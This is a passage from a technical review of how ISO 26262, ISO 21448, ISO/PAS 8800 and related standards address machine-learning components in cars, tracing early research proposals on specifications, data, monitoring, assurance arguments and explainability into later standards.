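This approach does not require a new edition of any standard, because ISO 26262 already requires a safety case. If a track test shows that the detector misses people wearing reflective strips, developers can add a claim about clothing and the evidence for it without waiting for a standards committee. They also have to explain why each test matters for the risk, whereas a team following a table of methods can apply one merely because it is listed.

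However, the developers choose the claims, the evidence and the acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers could accept different miss rates for the same function. Without a common list of requirements, an assessor also has to know enough about machine learning to notice what is missing from the argument. Borg and colleagues cite a NASA report that found a gap in expertise between regulators and engineers, and one respondent to their survey described a similar gap in the process industry.

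### Interviews, workshops and a survey

Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, looked for the most critical gaps between ISO 26262 and machine learning and named three adaptations that the standard needs. Henriksson (2020), in *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications*, summarises them:

- **Model training.** Developers need methods to ensure that what the model learns, and how it generalises, matches the function they designed.
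- **Model sensitivity.** They need methods to check robustness, for instance by making small changes to known inputs and confirming that the model still performs satisfactorily.
- **Test case design.** Test cases must be more diverse, because a test set that resembles the training set gives false confidence. Testing should also measure the model's uncertainty and detect situations outside the function's scope.

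The study was exploratory and included only two interviews, so it cannot show how widely engineers shared these concerns. The word "satisfactorily" does not specify the required performance, and neither does the threshold in the lane-keeping example.

Borg and colleagues gathered more evidence in a project described in *SMILE* (Englund, Borg and Duran, 2017) and funded through a joint programme of the Swedish government and the car industry. Their six workshops with industry partners left several questions about ISO 26262 unanswered.

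One question was whether a deep network is a software unit or a component made up of units. Salay and Czarnecki treated it as a single unit, and Henriksson and colleagues proposed the same. Radlak and colleagues rejected this as a starting point because they wanted development to begin with the function of the whole vehicle. If the network is a component, engineers have to decide which of its parts count as units before they can test them.

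Participants also asked what complete test coverage means for a network and how much coverage is enough. They did not know which measures of accuracy to use, or whether to set targets for them in the requirements and verify the network against those targets. The choice of measure matters for the workshops' example, a camera that detects animals. If one image in 1,000 contains an animal, a detector that never reports an animal is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

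In July and August 2017, 49 practitioners answered an online survey. Twenty worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace.

| Answer | Respondents | Share of all 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning in safety-critical applications will be important to my organisation | 29 | 59.2% |
| My organisation finds it particularly hard to verify and validate learned features | 29 | 59.2% |
| My organisation is well prepared for this work | 10 | 20.4% |
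| Robustness is an extremely important challenge | 29 | 59.2% |
| Simulated test cases are an extremely promising solution | 18 | 36.7% |

The 29 respondents may not have been the same people each time. Seven did not rate robustness, so the share among those who did was 69 per cent. It is less clear what they meant by "robustness", because workshop participants often used the word to mean little more than something they could trust.

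The team recruited a convenience sample through its own network and LinkedIn groups, and people who already worried about the subject may have been more likely to answer. Even with a random sample of 49, the true share of well-prepared organisations could have been from about 11 to 34 per cent. The answers to the closed questions also have no separate figures for the car industry.

None of the respondents considered themselves experts in machine learning. Sixteen could build a machine learning system alone or with guidance, 25 knew the basic concepts, and eight knew nothing about it. This probably affected how they ranked the challenges, because respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to give more weight to the opacity of neural networks (a correlation of 0.61) and to the enormous number of possible inputs (0.54). A survey of experts might have ranked robustness lower.

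The survey answers are evidence that companies wanted help, but they don't show whether companies wanted ISO to amend ISO 26262 or replace it, because the survey had no question about this. One free-text comment is more relevant to that choice, describing the "end of predictability" as a disruptive change that requires a paradigm shift.

None of the solutions in the 64 papers addressed how to specify requirements or integrate learned and conventional components, so neither an amendment to ISO 26262 nor a new standard could have relied on the literature for the hardest part. Most of the proposals used formal proofs, control theory or probability. The practitioners preferred simulated tests and considered probabilistic methods the least promising, although a limit on a detector's error rate is itself probabilistic.

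### Process rigour and measured performance

For software, ISO 26262 accepts rigorous development in place of a measured error rate. Amending its methods or adding new evidence to its existing work products does not change this unless someone also sets a numerical limit on errors. Suppose two teams follow the workflow of Radlak and colleagues and complete every document, but one team's detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and the other's misses 5 per cent. Both teams may comply, because each has defined its own threshold. To object to the worse detector, an assessor needs an argument about acceptable risk, which was the starting point for Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann.

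A measured error rate depends in turn on the process. In the lane-keeping example, a trained network called LaneNet proposes the labels and people correct them. The detector that developers then train is also a LaneNet. If the labellers overlook an error that both networks make, the wrong label will match the detector's wrong answer, and the test will count that answer as correct. Rigour cannot replace measurement, but developers need rules about who labels the images and who checks the labels before they can trust the error rate.

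A new standard does not necessarily establish how to measure performance. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, counts 103 methods in ISO 21448 for reducing risk, but notes that the standard does not explain how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. Henriksson suggests reporting the risk of a wrong answer together with the coverage, the share of inputs the model accepts. In an invented example, a detector is wrong on 4 per cent of all images, but on only 1 per cent of those left after a monitor rejects the least familiar tenth. A safety engineer can compare the 1 per cent with a requirement, but must also ensure that the car can handle the rejected tenth.

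### What an adapted method still proves

Radlak and colleagues cite the 2017 analysis by Salay and colleagues as showing that 70 per cent of the highly recommended unit-level techniques apply to machine learning directly or after adaptation, though the original count suggests about 60 per cent. Henriksson cites the same analysis for the finding that, at ASIL D, roughly two thirds of the techniques either do not apply or need adaptation. These figures can both be true because Radlak and colleagues group the techniques that need adaptation with those that apply directly, while Henriksson groups them with those that do not apply. How much of ISO 26262 remains usable therefore depends largely on how useful those techniques are after adaptation.

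Salay and Czarnecki considered fault injection applicable to a trained network. Henriksson agrees that engineers can corrupt a random weight, but argues that this does not demonstrate robustness, because a network may have millions of weights and nobody can test enough combinations. Engineers can still use a random sample of single faults to estimate how often one corrupted memory cell would change the detector's output, but not to find out whether an intact detector recognises a person wearing reflective strips.

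Henriksson suggests replacing fault injection with a method based on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network so that it does not fit the training data too closely. Engineers can leave dropout on after training, process the same image several times and measure how much the outputs vary. Wide variation suggests that the prediction is uncertain. This may reveal more about unfamiliar pedestrians than fault injection does, but it does not test for corrupted memory, so an assessor who accepts it as an adapted form of fault injection is accepting evidence about a different problem.

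If ISO 26262 stated its methods by intent, the assessor of each project would have to decide whether such a substitute is good enough. With a new standard, a committee could decide for everyone, and with a safety case, the developers would have to persuade the assessor. Whoever decides needs to know how well the adapted method finds weaknesses. Radlak and colleagues point out that Salay and colleagues did not examine this, though their own paper leaves open which testing techniques suit machine learning at all. To help answer this, researchers could train a detector on images without wheelchair users, give it to engineers who do not know about the omission, and see whether they find it using the adapted method. None of these proposals included such a trial.

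## Early concerns that later standards adopted

ISO has since used all three approaches. It is revising ISO 26262, it has published separate documents about AI in vehicles, and the main one relies on a safety case for each project. These documents deal with seven concerns from the early papers: missing specifications, performance insufficiencies, data requirements, distributional shift, architectural safety measures, the assurance argument and misuse by drivers.

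A developer's obligations on each concern depend on whether ISO put it in a requirement, a recommendation or an informative annex. A company that claims to conform to an ISO document must meet its requirements but has more freedom with its recommendations. Informative annexes contain only explanations and examples. ISO sells the full texts, but the definitions in ISO 21448 and the clause titles of ISO/PAS 8800 are free to read. A title shows what a clause covers, and usually whether it contains requirements, but not how strict they are.

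### The four documents

ISO 21448:2022 is the general standard for SOTIF. A table in its introduction lists the causes of hazardous events and the standards that cover them, with a separate row for functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms (ISO, 2022). The guidance specific to machine learning is in Annex D.2, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists under the title "Implications for Machine Learning". Annex D is informative, so a manufacturer can conform to the standard without following the annex.

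BSI's *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence* proposed the document that became ISO/PAS 8800:2024. The document's two main tasks were to fill gaps in ISO 26262 concerning AI components and to harmonise the AI annexes in ISO 21448 and ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 report on automated driving. The published version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), concentrates on machine learning but applies to any AI method and any vehicle function, including those outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

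ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers AI in safety functions across all industries. As a Technical Report, it provides information but sets no requirements. It classifies AI by the task it performs and by how well existing standards can demonstrate its safety. Existing standards are enough for Class I, which would presumably include a decision tree small enough for a reviewer to read but not a deep network that detects pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800 does not explicitly use these classes, but it adapts the report's ideas on redundancy, testing and development tools.

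ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), replaced ISO/TR 4804. It gives guidance on driving automation at levels 3 and 4, where the system drives without constant human supervision, so it does not cover an emergency brake that assists a human driver. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

### Successors under way in December 2026

ISO plans to replace the PAS on AI with a full standard in several parts, having abandoned two earlier projects to revise it as a multi-part PAS. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will contain general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI or its application, and later parts can refine them for machine learning. The 2024 edition of the PAS remains in force meanwhile, but a PAS can last only six years, so ISO must replace or withdraw it by December 2030.

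Simkin expected TR 5469 to continue as a Technical Specification, which can contain requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 appears to be the successor, since its Part 2 has the same main title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

The third edition of ISO 26262 will probably appear in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA. National standards bodies have until early January 2027 to vote on the drafts of Part 5, on hardware, and Part 8, on supporting processes. Both drafts still exclude the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, so a detector that misses people without malfunctioning seems likely to remain outside the standard.

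The early papers mostly analysed Part 6 of ISO 26262, and the successor to its 2018 edition (*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*) was still a working draft in April 2026. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), an article by the certification company UL, lists AI updates among the topics the new edition needs to cover, so ISO may yet add something about trained models.

| Document | Published | Latest known step towards a successor |
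|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | June 2022 | ISO began to study a working draft of the second edition in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | December 2024 | ISO registered Parts 1 and 2 of the full standard, ISO 8800, in October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | 2024 | ISO/IEC registered Part 2 of TS 22440 in May 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | April 2025 | ISO marked it for revision in December 2025 |
| ISO 26262:2018 | December 2018 | ISO opened 12-week ballots on draft Parts 5 and 8 in October 2026 |

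### How ISO 21448 joins specification and performance

Suppose a learned detector misses a wheelchair user because of the chair's shape. ISO 21448 calls the wheelchair a triggering condition, which activates a functional insufficiency in the detector. The detector then wrongly outputs "no pedestrian", which is an output insufficiency. If the car then fails to brake, that is vehicle-level hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on other circumstances, such as whether the driver brakes in time.

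The insufficiency may be one of specification or of performance. ISO defines an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete" that contributes to hazardous behaviour under some triggering condition. The word "possibly" means that a complete specification can also be insufficient, as was the specification of the airbag that opened over a pothole.

A note to the definition of "insufficiency of specification" extends the term to requirements that engineers derive from the specification or from a safety analysis. This would seem to include data set requirements. If those requirements omit wheelchair users and the network fails to detect one, the cause is an insufficiency of specification. If the requirements cover wheelchair users and the developers collected the images, but the network still fails to recognise a wheelchair user, the cause is a performance insufficiency.

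Developers may not know whether a missed detection comes from an insufficient specification or a performance limitation. For example, the data may contain wheelchair users but too few at dusk, when nobody had specified how many there should be. Because a single term covers both causes, developers have to deal with the missed detection before they know which one applies. They still need to find out in order to choose a remedy, since better requirements will not extend a camera's range.

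"Functional insufficiency" in ISO 21448 is narrower than "underspecification" in the 2018 paper by Gauerhof, Munk and Burton. They treat a specification that omits firefighters as a problem in itself, while under the standard it is only a potential functional insufficiency until someone establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. It may never contribute if the trained detector happens to recognise firefighters. But retraining could change that even if the specification stays the same, so a team has reason to keep a list of currently harmless gaps and check them again after each update.

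ISO also distinguishes single-point from multiple-point insufficiencies, as ISO 26262 does for hardware faults. If the learned detector alone decides whether to brake, its failure to recognise wheelchair users is a single-point insufficiency. If a separate radar program can also trigger the brake, the car hits the person only when both fail, though a single triggering condition may cause both failures.

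Some engineers would call all of these systematic faults, and ISO accepts that they could. It keeps the categories separate because the remedies in ISO 21448 differ from those in ISO 26262 and complement them. This partly answers Spanfelner and colleagues, who had wanted ISO 26262 to cover insufficient models. ISO 21448 excludes airbags and stability control, the two examples in Spanfelner and colleagues' warning, because engineers already have well-established and trusted methods for verifying them.

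### Three kinds of error in ISO/PAS 8800

A manufacturer must address both malfunctions and insufficiencies, and either can cause the same wrong output. ISO therefore includes three kinds of error in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. The examples below show each kind in the pedestrian detector.

| Kind of error | Example | Cars affected | Standard on which ISO/PAS 8800 builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The network has not learned to recognise wheelchair users | All cars with this network | ISO 21448 |
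| Systematic error | A programming mistake swaps the red and blue values of each image before the network receives it | All cars with this program | ISO 26262 |
| Random hardware error | A defective memory cell changes one of the network's weights | One car | ISO 26262 |

The wording of the document's scope changed during drafting. In March 2023, according to Simkin, the draft scope referred to functional insufficiencies, "classic systematic faults" and random hardware faults. In safety engineering, a fault is the cause of an error, which is an incorrect state or result. The published scope refers to output insufficiencies and errors, so it starts from what goes wrong in the AI element rather than its cause. The scope of the planned ISO 8800 series uses only the term "AI errors". This is close to the position of Salay and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that different faults in a learned component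 all lead to a wrong output.

ISO/PAS 8800 still does not treat the three kinds alike. For malfunctions, it tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262. For insufficiencies, it extends ISO 21448 and proposes a causal model, from which developers derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. A team that sees the detector miss someone on a test track therefore has to find out why before it knows which measures apply. But it can do this within one process, and the functional safety and SOTIF teams are less likely to each assume that the other is responsible.

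### From a definition of pedestrians to limits on errors

Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to compensate for the missing specification by writing the strongest partial specification they could. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the problem in Clause 9, on deriving AI safety requirements. The titles of the clause's sections on supervised learning suggest a different emphasis. They refer to refining the definition of the input space, restricting the occurrence of output insufficiencies, and metrics, measurements and thresholds.

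Hawkins's stop-sign detector illustrates such requirements. Its developers specify where it must work and how often it must be right, without defining a stop sign in terms of pixels. They don't have to settle whether a complete specification is possible in principle, but a limit on the average error rate can hide systematic misses.

ISO 21448 defines two terms that connect such limits to risk on the road. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, for instance one accident in a certain number of kilometres, though it may be purely qualitative. A validation target is a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples use the letters X and Y in place of figures, much as the Bosch researchers' requirements did in 2017 and 2018.

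A newer project, jointly led by Chinese and American experts, aims to supply figures in an international standard for AI safety in cars, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by the broadcaster CRI. The report describes current standards as limited to general principles and guidelines, without detailed rules for automated driving. Li Bo, of the Chinese research institute for automotive standards, gives a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident in 10,000 operating hours. Developers would divide this limit among AI subsystems in different scenarios.

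Manufacturers could test whether a system meets a limit of this size. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 hours without an incident, or 300 hours for each of 100 test cars. If four subsystems share the limit equally, each may cause only one incident in 40,000 hours, and showing this takes about 120,000 hours per subsystem. That is still far less than the 300 million hours needed to verify the hardware target for ASIL D, but the comparison is fair only if an "incident" is as serious as the violation of a safety goal.

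### Data requirements and distributional shift

Of all the early proposals, the requirements for data sets have the clearest counterpart. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, "Data-related considerations", takes up about 16 pages and is the longest clause in the document. It includes general requirements and a list of work products, so a company has to produce documents about its data and not only the data themselves. Many of the steps correspond to those of Salay and Czarnecki:

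| Step in ISO/PAS 8800 | Closest requirement in the 2018 report |
|---|---|
| Dataset safety analysis | MLDS3 covers part of it, the uncertainty in the data |
| Dataset requirements development | 6.4.1ML, second half |
| Dataset design | MLVT1, on dividing the data into three sets |
| Dataset implementation | MLDS1, on collecting the data |
| Dataset verification | MLDS2, on checking the data against the requirements |
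| Dataset validation | 6.4.8ML asks a related question about the requirements |
| Dataset maintenance | None |

The correspondence is based on titles, so the individual requirements may differ more than the table suggests. The titles still show two additions, a dataset safety analysis at the beginning and maintenance at the end. Safety engineers normally ask how a design could fail and what harm would follow. In a dataset safety analysis, they can ask the same about the data, for example what happens if the labellers overlook people in dark clothes. Maintenance addresses the possibility that a dataset becomes outdated after the developers have finished it.

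The 2017 safety case had a sub-goal on distributional shift, which makes a data set outdated. Salay and Czarnecki later included this shift in their analysis of training (MLTR1). ISO has moved much of the work on it to Clause 14, "Measures during operation", which also contains general requirements. The counterpart in ISO 21448 is Clause 13, which applies to SOTIF in general.

The section titles of Clause 14 imply a sequence. Suppose a new type of electric scooter becomes popular and a detector often misses its riders. The manufacturer collects data from the field, evaluates the risk and chooses a countermeasure. If it retrains the detector, it has to validate and approve the new version before installing it in cars, because the update might correct the errors with scooters but introduce new ones elsewhere.

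Collecting the right data is hard because a car does not record a pedestrian it failed to detect. The manufacturer needs some other sign of the error, such as sudden braking by the driver. In ISO's draft of August 2024, the section "Distributional shift and its mitigation" was in Annex G, which is informative. Manufacturers must address the safety of the AI system in operation, but the annex does not oblige them to use any particular method of detecting a shift.

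### Architectural safety measures

Heckemann and colleagues wanted to surround complex software with a verified safety cage, and in 2017 Salay and colleagues wanted the standard to require fault tolerance. ISO/PAS 8800 covers this subject in Clause 10, on selecting AI technologies and architectural and development measures. The clause sets general requirements but lists the measures under the heading "Examples". The informative Annex G gives more detail, and in the draft it included a section on architectural redundancy. ISO therefore appears to require a suitable choice of measures, not a specific pattern such as an ensemble or a cage.

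This flexibility is sensible because the right mechanism depends on the safety goal. Making cages compulsory, for example, would not have helped the construction worker in the SMIRK tests. But it also lets a developer choose a weak mechanism, and an assessor then has to argue from the safety case that it is inadequate.

ISO/PAS 8800 also goes beyond the early idea of using a conventional program to monitor a learned one. Its guidance covers both AI that performs the function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, which was itself a neural network. SMIRK's developers would therefore need safety requirements, suitable data and tests for the anomaly detector as well as for the pedestrian detector.

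### The assurance argument

In 2017, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann offered their safety case as an illustration. The assurance argument is now central to ISO/PAS 8800. According to ISO's introduction, detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk are not possible because AI has so many applications and the technology changes so fast. The document therefore concentrates on principles that each project can use to build its own argument. The same difficulty led Borg and colleagues to call for new standards, and ISO does not claim to have overcome it in the new document.

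Clause 8 contains the requirements for the argument. Annex B, which is informative, has an example that the draft described as a pattern for supervised machine learning. The draft also had a section on assurance claim points, which mark places in an argument where developers add a second argument about how much to trust the first. One of ISO's examples supports an assumption, another an inference and a third a piece of evidence.

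A claim point on an inference could address the main weakness of the 2017 safety case, its unproven list of five causes. Developers would have to explain why they believe the five are enough. They might compare the list with the causes of all the errors they found in testing. A sixth cause could still exist, but an assessor would see how thoroughly they had looked for one.

The argument also no longer ends with the car's release. Clause 14 has a section on "continual, periodic re-evaluation" of the argument. This makes sense for a pedestrian detector, because an assumption about how people look or where they walk can become false even if the software doesn't change.

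ISO/PAS 8800 does not determine which risk is acceptable. Hazard and risk analysis are outside its scope, and developers carry them out for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or under a more specific standard such as ISO/TS 5083. Clause 8 has a section on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, but manufacturers can still start with different targets.

### Misuse by drivers

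Salay and colleagues proposed widening the definition of "hazard" to include harm from interactions between people and the vehicle. ISO 21448 now has a wider definition, though not quite the one they suggested. It takes the ISO 26262 definition and replaces "malfunctioning" behaviour with "hazardous" behaviour at the vehicle level. A car that works as designed but confuses its driver can therefore be a source of hazard.

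ISO has also changed the place of misuse. In the 2019 document, ISO defined SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The 2022 definition mentions only functional insufficiencies. Misuse is still within the scope, but ISO now divides it according to its effect:

- Direct misuse can trigger the hazardous behaviour. A driver might switch on a motorway function in a city, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign.
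- Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse, but does not cause the hazardous behaviour. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car cannot correct its mistake.

ISO illustrates indirect misuse with a motorway assistant that uses a camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. In this example, harm requires that the driver is inattentive, that some condition prevents the camera from detecting this, and that another condition makes the assistant steer wrongly. These conditions need not be independent, so multiplying their small probabilities may not give the correct probability of harm. A low sun, for example, could impair both the driver camera and the road-facing camera.

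ISO 21448 covers the analysis of misuse and measures against it in its main text (7.3.4 and 8.3.5), and ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on preventing misuse in the field. The gradual loss of driving skill that worried Salay and colleagues still does not count as misuse. Engineers can consider it when they judge how controllable a hazardous event is, provided they do not assume that the driver is fully practised.

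### Where the seven concerns appear

| Concern | Early source | Place in the standards | Status | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing specification | Spanfelner and colleagues, 2012 | ISO 21448, 3.12; ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 9 | Definition; requirements | Limits on errors supplement the description of the object |
| Performance insufficiency | Spanfelner and colleagues, 2012 | ISO 21448, 3.22 and Clause 7 | Definition; guidance in the main text | Applies to any technology, learned or not |
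| Data requirements | Salay and Czarnecki, 2018 | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 11 | Requirements | Safety analysis and maintenance of the data |
| Distributional shift | Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017 | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 14 and Annex G | Requirements for operation; informative methods | Work continues after release |
| Architectural measures | Heckemann and colleagues, 2011 | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 10 and Annex G | Requirements for selection; informative examples | The safety mechanism may itself use AI |
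| Assurance argument | Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017 | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 8 and Annex B | Requirements; informative example | Periodic re-evaluation |
| Misuse by drivers | Salay and colleagues, 2017 | ISO 21448, 3.11, 3.17, 7.3.4 and 8.3.5 | Definitions; guidance in the main text | Separate treatment of direct and indirect misuse |

### Evidence that the papers influenced the standards

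Citations are the best evidence of influence, because a committee can arrive at the same idea as a paper without having read it. The bibliography of ISO 21448 lists two works by researchers who wrote the early analyses: a 2017 article by Koopman and Wagner, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety: An Interdisciplinary Challenge*, and a 2019 paper by Phan, Khan, Salay and Czarnecki on measuring uncertainty with Bayesian methods. Salay and Czarnecki had recommended these methods in 2018 for judging a detector's confidence.

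Both entries are among six consecutive works, and the other four are about uncertainty and interpretability in machine learning. The next entries concern communication between vehicles, the subject of Annex D.4, so ISO probably cites the six in Annex D.2. One of them, by Lapuschkin and colleagues, examines models that give the right answer for the wrong reason, the problem behind Salay and Czarnecki's requirement MLTE1. None of the six is a requirement-by-requirement analysis of ISO 26262. The citations show that the committee knew some of these researchers' work, but not that it took the concept of functional insufficiency or any specific requirement from them.

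For SOTIF, the influence may have run from the standard to the papers. Salay and Czarnecki had a draft of the SOTIF document when they wrote their 2018 report, and they assigned performance limits and misuse to it. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann wrote about functional insufficiencies in 2017, before the committee published its first document in January 2019. But publication dates are weak evidence of who had an idea first when a committee works on a text for years before releasing it.

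The connections between the standards are better documented. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises concepts from Annex D.2 of ISO 21448 and Annex B of ISO/TS 5083. An idea from a paper cited in Annex D.2 could have reached ISO/PAS 8800 this way, even if nobody on its committee had read the paper.

Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800, a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, appears to follow most directly from the Waterloo studies, but the similarity is weak evidence of influence. In ISO's draft, one section of the annex tailored Part 6 and another dealt with Part 4, on the system level. The original proposal had called for gaps in ISO 26262 to be addressed, and anyone with this task would have gone through Part 6. The labels A2 and S1, which appear in both the draft of Annex B and the 2017 safety case, are also weak evidence, because in Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety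 arguments, A stands for an assumption and S for a strategy.

Burton's paper *A Causal Model of Safety Assurance for Machine Learning* (2022), published two years before ISO/PAS 8800, bases safety cases on a causal model and defines four categories of evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 also contains a causal model of insufficiencies, and its Clause 8 has a section called "Categories of evidence". Burton had also co-written the 2017 safety case, so this is a plausible path from the early papers to the standard. The standard's foreword lists a subcommittee but no individual authors, so it can't be used to confirm who contributed the model.

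## Early proposals that later standards weakened or left out

The Waterloo researchers also made six proposals that have no obvious successor among the requirements of current standards. Whether ISO dropped them is unconfirmed. ISO publishes the introduction and headings of ISO/PAS 8800 for free but sells the rest, and Hawkins restates many, but not all, of the document's mandatory requirements. A proposal missing from both sources could still be in the full text.

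| Proposal | Fate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program wherever developers can fully specify the requirement | Absent, unconfirmed | Developers must justify that the chosen AI is capable, but no known requirement makes them justify using AI at all |
| Use the most interpretable model that will do the job | Preference absent, unconfirmed; related techniques optional | An informative annex covers saliency maps and interpretable features |
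| Use only causally related features | Optional, perhaps also weaker | The same annex has a section on verifying feature selection |
| Explain the reason for each test result | Kept in weaker form | Developers look for the causes of errors, but no known requirement covers the reasons for passes |
| Confine learning to single components | Contradicted by the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO restricts neither the AI method nor the vehicle function |
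| Rewrite the code-oriented tables by intent | Kept in weaker form | ISO/PAS 8800 has requirements stated by purpose, but the tables in ISO 26262 remain |

### Programming first

MLIN1, proposed in 2018, required developers to write a conventional program instead of using machine learning if a program was acceptable. The closest requirement that Hawkins reports is to justify that the selected AI technologies can fulfil the AI safety requirements. A team could meet this requirement with a neural network even if a short program would also handle the task.

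ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance. Ordinary programs have controlled engines for decades, but this design can still comply with MLIN1, which applies only to safety requirements. It complies if a conventional program keeps the engine within safe limits and the AI only tunes it within those limits.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes a harder case, a model that estimates how much charge a car battery has left. Conventional methods include counting the charge that enters and leaves, measuring the voltage at rest and modelling the cells' chemistry. The estimate is difficult because the battery's behaviour depends on its temperature, age and discharge rate, but AI models can capture these relationships. Underestimating the charge is closely associated with the worst hazard the researchers consider, gas from the battery entering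 the passenger compartment.

Their design adds a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature and can block the estimate to prevent the battery from overheating uncontrollably. This preserves part of the idea behind MLIN1, because a conventional program takes over a safety requirement. However, the researchers point out that a monitor relieves the AI of all safety requirements only if it can intervene for every way the AI might fail. Their monitor covers some of these failures, so the AI still has safety requirements. Under MLIN1, the researchers would also have had to ask whether a conventional estimator could acceptably meet those requirements.

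Battery charge estimation is a good argument for leaving MLIN1 out. "Remaining charge as a percentage of capacity" is a complete definition, so MLIN1's main criterion favours a program, even if a trained model would estimate the charge more accurately.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a recall that supports keeping this proposal. A manufacturer had programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h), which is illegal. Because the behavior was programmed, engineers could find the rule and change it. If a network had learned the same habit from recordings of human drivers, they would have had to change the data, retrain the network and check what else had changed. A team can prove that a network is capable of stopping without considering this extra work.

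### Interpretable models and causal features

The MLMS1 proposal was to use the most interpretable model that was expressive enough, and the MLFS1 proposal was to provide an analysis showing that every feature was causally related to the output. Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft has three related headings: "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Latent features are those a network forms internally.

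All three sections fit within about two pages of the draft, and the annex is only informative. The heading on feature selection does not mention causation. Developers might verify only that a feature improves the results, and in a biased data set, the average brightness of an image could do that.

O'Brien recommends a method that looks for such dependence from the outside. Engineers test the model in different contexts x, measure its failure rate λ(x) in each, and estimate how likely each context is in a new operating domain O. The expected failure rate there is

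λ_O = Σ λ(x) · p_O(x).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings and misses 1 per cent of people on a crossing but 9 per cent elsewhere. If 90 per cent of the people in the test images are on crossings, the detector misses 1.8 per cent overall. On a route where only 30 per cent of people are on crossings, it misses 6.6 per cent. Engineers can discover this problem without knowing the network's features, but only if they recorded which people were on crossings. MLFS1 was also meant to reveal dependence on things nobody had thought to record.

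#### How well explanation methods work

Whether ISO should have made MLFS1 compulsory depends partly on whether anyone can carry it out. Salay and Czarnecki suggested using LIME. Its developers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, had already tested it on people in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that all the wolves had snow behind them, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students named snow as a feature the model might be using, and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 named snow and only 3 trusted the model.

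Later experiments cast doubt on some saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer. Since this destroys what a network has learned, a map that explains the network's output should change. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the upper layers were random, although simple gradient maps and ordinary Grad-CAM did. An assessor could therefore see a convincing outline of a pedestrian that has little to do with why the network detected one.

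Another study by Adebayo and colleagues, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), is closer to an assessor's situation. They trained networks to rely on artificial signals, such as a blurred background, and tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for inconspicuous signals such as blur. Some also falsely indicated that a network relied on a signal.

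These results are a good reason not to require saliency maps, because a team could meet the requirement with a misleading one. They are a weaker reason to leave out MLFS1, which requires an analysis but doesn't specify a method. Developers could, for example, edit the zebra crossings out of test images and measure how many more people the detector misses, although they would first have to suspect that it relies on the crossings.

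### Reasons for passing a test

Salay and Czarnecki introduced MLTE1 because they regarded passing a test for the wrong reason as unintended functionality. ISO kept this aim. According to Hawkins, verification under ISO/PAS 8800 must provide evidence to support confidence that the AI system has no unintended functionality or properties. Developers can choose how to provide that evidence. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* lists explanation techniques as one example of a test method, along with others such as statistical tests and deliberately disturbed inputs.

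Developers pay more attention to why tests fail than to why they pass. In the typical analysis the battery researchers describe, engineers respond to an error found in testing by assessing the risk, looking for the root cause in the requirements, data or model design, and then choosing countermeasures. ISO's draft also has a section on safety analysis based on test results. Neither Hawkins nor the published headings mention a similar analysis of passes.

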